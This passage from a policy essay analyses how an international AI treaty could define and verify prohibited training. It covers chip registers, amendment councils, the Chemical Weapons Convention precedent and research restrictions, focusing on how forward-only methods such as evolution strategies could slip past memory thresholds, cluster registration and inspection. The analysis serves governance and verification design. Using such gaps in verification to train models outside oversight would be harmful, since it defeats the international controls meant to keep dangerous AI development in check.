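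The inspector would need records linking scores to updates. Tests of total energy use or chip time can't provide this link, because the same forward pass can be part of a service or a training run.

### Registering the chips

A hardware register does not depend on a definition of training. Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to declare the location, type, number and connections of the chips in every large cluster, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends registering clusters that exceed a limit on either processing speed or accelerator memory.

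A memory limit is less effective against forward-only training. MIRI's limit is 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. A typical Adam set-up needs 16 bytes per weight, so the limit allows a model with at most 80 billion weights. A forward-only run needs only about 2 bytes per weight, which allows up to 640 billion. Both figures leave out the memory for intermediate values. A drafter who chose the limit with backpropagation in mind would set it about eight times too high for forward-only training.

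The register would also miss small runs, since 16 H100s could complete the ES run on a 14-billion-weight model in about a day. A lower limit would cover more of these runs, but MIRI expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Registration also covers chips that forecast the weather or render films. Their owners would have to declare them and accept inspections, which is much less disruptive than a ban. But a register shows only that the chips exist, so inspectors would still need a definition of training to decide which uses to forbid.

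### Letting a technical body amend the definition

A technical body could add new methods as they appear. In the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the Executive Council can change a definition by majority vote if the members can't reach consensus within 24 hours. MIRI's draft gives the decision to a council that initially consists of only the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

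A veto makes it risky to start with a narrow test and plan to broaden it later. By the time ES became powerful enough to worry about, one of the two countries might have invested heavily in it and could block the amendment. A general definition is easier to agree on before either country has much to lose.

The opposite risk is that the body broadens the definition too far. Governments may be reluctant to sign a treaty whose meaning a committee can change, and companies may be reluctant to invest under one.

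The technical body would also need to know about new methods. Under MIRI's draft, it would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to keep up with progress in algorithms. The known ES runs are below that range, so the body would have to learn about such runs from published research or informants.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general definition with lists that its members can amend. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit those purposes. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists because industry uses so much of it, but it is a chemical weapon if an army uses it to gas people.

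The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to routine inspection, with the strictest rules for those on Schedule 1. A gap in the lists therefore weakens inspection, but the missing chemical is still illegal as a weapon.

This mattered in March 2018, when attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that the substance was not on the schedules (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019), but the general definition still covered it.

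In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but one country objected. Russia had meanwhile made its own proposals, which it modified after consulting the other three countries, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The member states adopted both sets of changes by consensus on 27 November 2019, almost 21 months after the attack. Chemistry World reports that these were the first chemicals added since the convention took effect.

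The new entries describe most of the chemicals by structure. In the two families from the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal, for example, the formula allows carbon chains of different lengths, up to ten atoms. One entry therefore covers many compounds, including some that nobody has made. But customs officers can't easily tell whether a compound belongs to a family. *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes proposed software that would let people without training in chemistry check.

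In 2020, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that apparently belonged to a related family the amended schedules still didn't cover. The general definition again applied.

An AI treaty could use the same structure. A general definition would decide what counts as training, and a list of known methods would determine which runs need routine reports and which tests inspectors should use. The treaty's limits would then apply to a new method from the start, even if it took two years to add the method to the list. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already borrows some of the convention's principles for a ban on dangerous AI development.

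### Where the comparison fails

Purpose is much less useful for defining dangerous training than for defining chemical weapons. People rarely have an innocent reason to make a nerve agent, but a company improving a customer-service model and one building a superintelligence might both say they want a more capable model. The AI treaty has to rely on compute thresholds instead, which are only a rough guide to danger.

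Chemical weapons are also physical objects, so states can destroy them, whereas nobody can destroy an algorithm that thousands of people have downloaded. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) reports that member states have destroyed all 72,304 metric tons of chemical weapons they declared.

A laboratory can identify the chemical used in an attack from a sample, but a finished model provides much weaker evidence of how its developer trained it. In one earlier experiment, ES changed far more of the weights than GRPO did, but an inspector would need the original model to see this, and a developer could probably disguise it.

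Amendments may also need to be faster for AI. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly sevenfold in 21 months, the time between Salisbury and the amendment.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, sensibly warns that such precedents show that countries have done similar things before, but don't make the proposal normal or guarantee that it would work.

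### Restricting the research

Article VIII of the draft treaty is meant to stop new training methods from appearing. The version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, as well as the research on training methods mentioned earlier. The agency would classify restricted research as "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "banned". Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

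MIRI's draft has a narrower version, which restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The draft explicitly permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

The difference matters for MeZO, which the website's version could easily cover. MIRI's version restricts methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed, while MeZO used about 43 times as much compute as Adam. The ban on distributed methods would cover MeZO only if it made it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities or was designed to evade the compute thresholds. That ban is more likely to cover EGGROLL, because its workers exchange so little data. MIRI's commentary also mentions "brain-inspired AI" and "fast genetic algorithms" as fields the restrictions might later include. Many local learning rules are inspired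 by the brain, and genetic algorithms are closely related to ES.

MIRI gives three reasons for restricting research. First, steady progress would make small clusters dangerous. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a task that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one after three years, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Second, progress can come suddenly, as when the transformer reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Third, a new kind of AI might need far fewer chips than deep learning does.

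These reasons only partly apply to forward-only methods. Such methods already work with little memory and communication, so improving them could make small, scattered clusters more useful. But they would have to improve enormously before they could pre-train a model with less compute than backpropagation.

MIRI itself calls research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". In the United States they would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers model algorithms. They also call classifying AI research a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government order that blocks speech before publication. American courts rarely allow such orders. Scher co-wrote MIRI's draft, so its supporters know about the problem. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, because it makes some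 information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private researcher discovers it. But the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested this rule in the Supreme Court.

The restrictions might also fail in practice. *Restricting dangerous research* describes how the United States once treated encryption software as a munition and restricted even teaching it to foreign students. The government removed most of the controls in 2000. The post concludes that export controls on algorithms are hard to implement and can easily fail. Frontier AI is easier to control than encryption because it needs large numbers of specialised chips, but this advantage is smaller for forward-only fine-tuning, which can run on a single GPU.

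Enforcement would rely heavily on monitoring researchers. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require each country's agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Monitoring only these people would miss much of the work on ES, which comes largely from universities and a small corporate laboratory. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could write a basic ES program in an afternoon.

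A ban could make forward-only training harder to detect. Inspectors need examples of such runs to test their instruments, and need to know how well a developer could disguise one. Researchers can't provide either without studying the methods and sometimes improving them. If a treaty restricts this research, it should place work on detection in the "controlled" category, so that researchers can continue it under supervision.
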